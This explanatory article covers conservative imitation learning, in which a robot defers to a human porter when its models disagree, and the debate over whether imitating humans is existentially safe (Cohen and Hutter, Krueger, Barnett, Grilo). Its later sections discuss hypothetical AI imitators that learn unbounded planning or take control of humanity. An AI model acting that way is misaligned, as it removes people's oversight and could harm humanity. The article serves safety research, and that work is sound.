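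The robot also learns about the stop only by seeing the porter make one. On average that takes a million trips. If the porter had made all those trips herself, she would have stopped about a thousand times. The robot does much better if it can sense the reason for the stop. If a patient has visibly collapsed and the models disagree completely about what the porter would do, θ is 1 and the robot asks at once.

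### What the imitator needs

The robot asks only when its models disagree, so asking doesn't protect against an error that all the models share. The true demonstrator therefore has to be among them. Suppose the robot's only plausible model is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) while the porter follows (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). With no other model to disagree, the robot never asks, and it goes through intensive care three times as often as she does.

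In theory, the list can include every policy a computer program can compute, with shorter programs getting more starting weight. Even then, the designer has to set η a few orders of magnitude below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing this. They also accept that a computer model will never match a real demonstrator exactly, and hope that if the imitator's best model rarely causes bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too.

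The porter must remain available, and the robot must be able to wait for her. A robot on an errand can stop in a corridor, but a car on a motorway may have no safe way to pause. Theorems 4 and 5 also require that neither her choices nor the environment depend on who made the earlier decisions. This condition fails if the porter gets careless because the robot usually manages alone, or if nurses treat the robot's mistakes differently from hers. When she takes over, she chooses among the robot's own actions, so the method avoids the problem direct mimicry has when the demonstrator and the robot have different bodies.

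The remaining obstacle is computation. Restricting the list to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable, but still far from practical. In their 2024 paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues called the method intractable and said a workable approximation was an open question.

An ensemble, which is a set of separately trained networks, could stand in for the shortlist. Menda and colleagues had already used one in 2019, in an imitator that hands control to the demonstrator when the networks disagree enough, and found it more robust. Cohen and colleagues think ensembles may be a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to recommend them where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.

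In the hospital example, if five networks all give the operating theatre a probability of about 0.001, the lowest of the five is still about 0.001. The porter's probability for it is zero, so the density ratio is infinite no matter how closely the networks agree.

### Whether imitating humans is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the broader claim that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts such a disaster needs a careful argument for every step. They examine six arguments for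 this prediction and reject them all.

One of the six comes from David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a good imitator of their decisions should learn something close to their planning process, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the right one. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit and pursues its goals in dangerous ways. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is, and noted that small mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless.

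Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a model in which people act normally in most situations but optimise perfectly in a few would be oddly complicated. Even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success. If a small change would make a model fit better, an advanced learning algorithm should find it.

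This reply is convincing where the data distinguish the two planners, but weaker if the missing limit makes no difference in any recorded situation. Cohen's theorem about Bayesian imitators relies on such a case, the hypothesis that people will start maximising reward after an unprecedented event. An optimiser would look for this hypothesis, but an imitator that only samples from its predictions acts on it only as often as the hypothesis's weight implies, so the theorem and the safety argument are compatible. If the hypothesis takes 30 extra bits to describe, that is on the order of once in a billion.

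The most serious objection is to the premise about human history. When Grilo (2024) shared a preprint under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that no human has taken total control because none has been able to. We therefore have no data on what people would do with such power. Similarly, the porter's record does not show why she stays out of the operating theatre. Barnett agrees that imitators are probably safe, but thinks this is because they will not be powerful enough to take over.

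Grilo answered that most people lose interest in more wealth and power beyond some point, and that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would do the same. He also expected there to be many imitators, which would limit what any one of them could do. Barnett was not persuaded, and expected that at least 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could get it and spend it.

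Barnett's objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, since even a tyrant usually wants subjects and a family. But if "very few" means that one person in a million would use such power to kill everyone, a perfect imitator of a randomly chosen person would have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller also objected that some groups want most of humanity dead and could train imitators of themselves. Grilo replied that such groups are unlikely to be able to afford the most powerful models, and that the leading models imitate people in general.

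That last point is weak because developers train leading language models further with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter exclude from their claim systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, which they consider dangerous.

The conservative imitator partly answers Barnett. If it ever had the chance to take control of humanity, its models would probably predict different things about what a person would do, since there is no record of anyone facing that choice. It would then probably ask a real person to decide.
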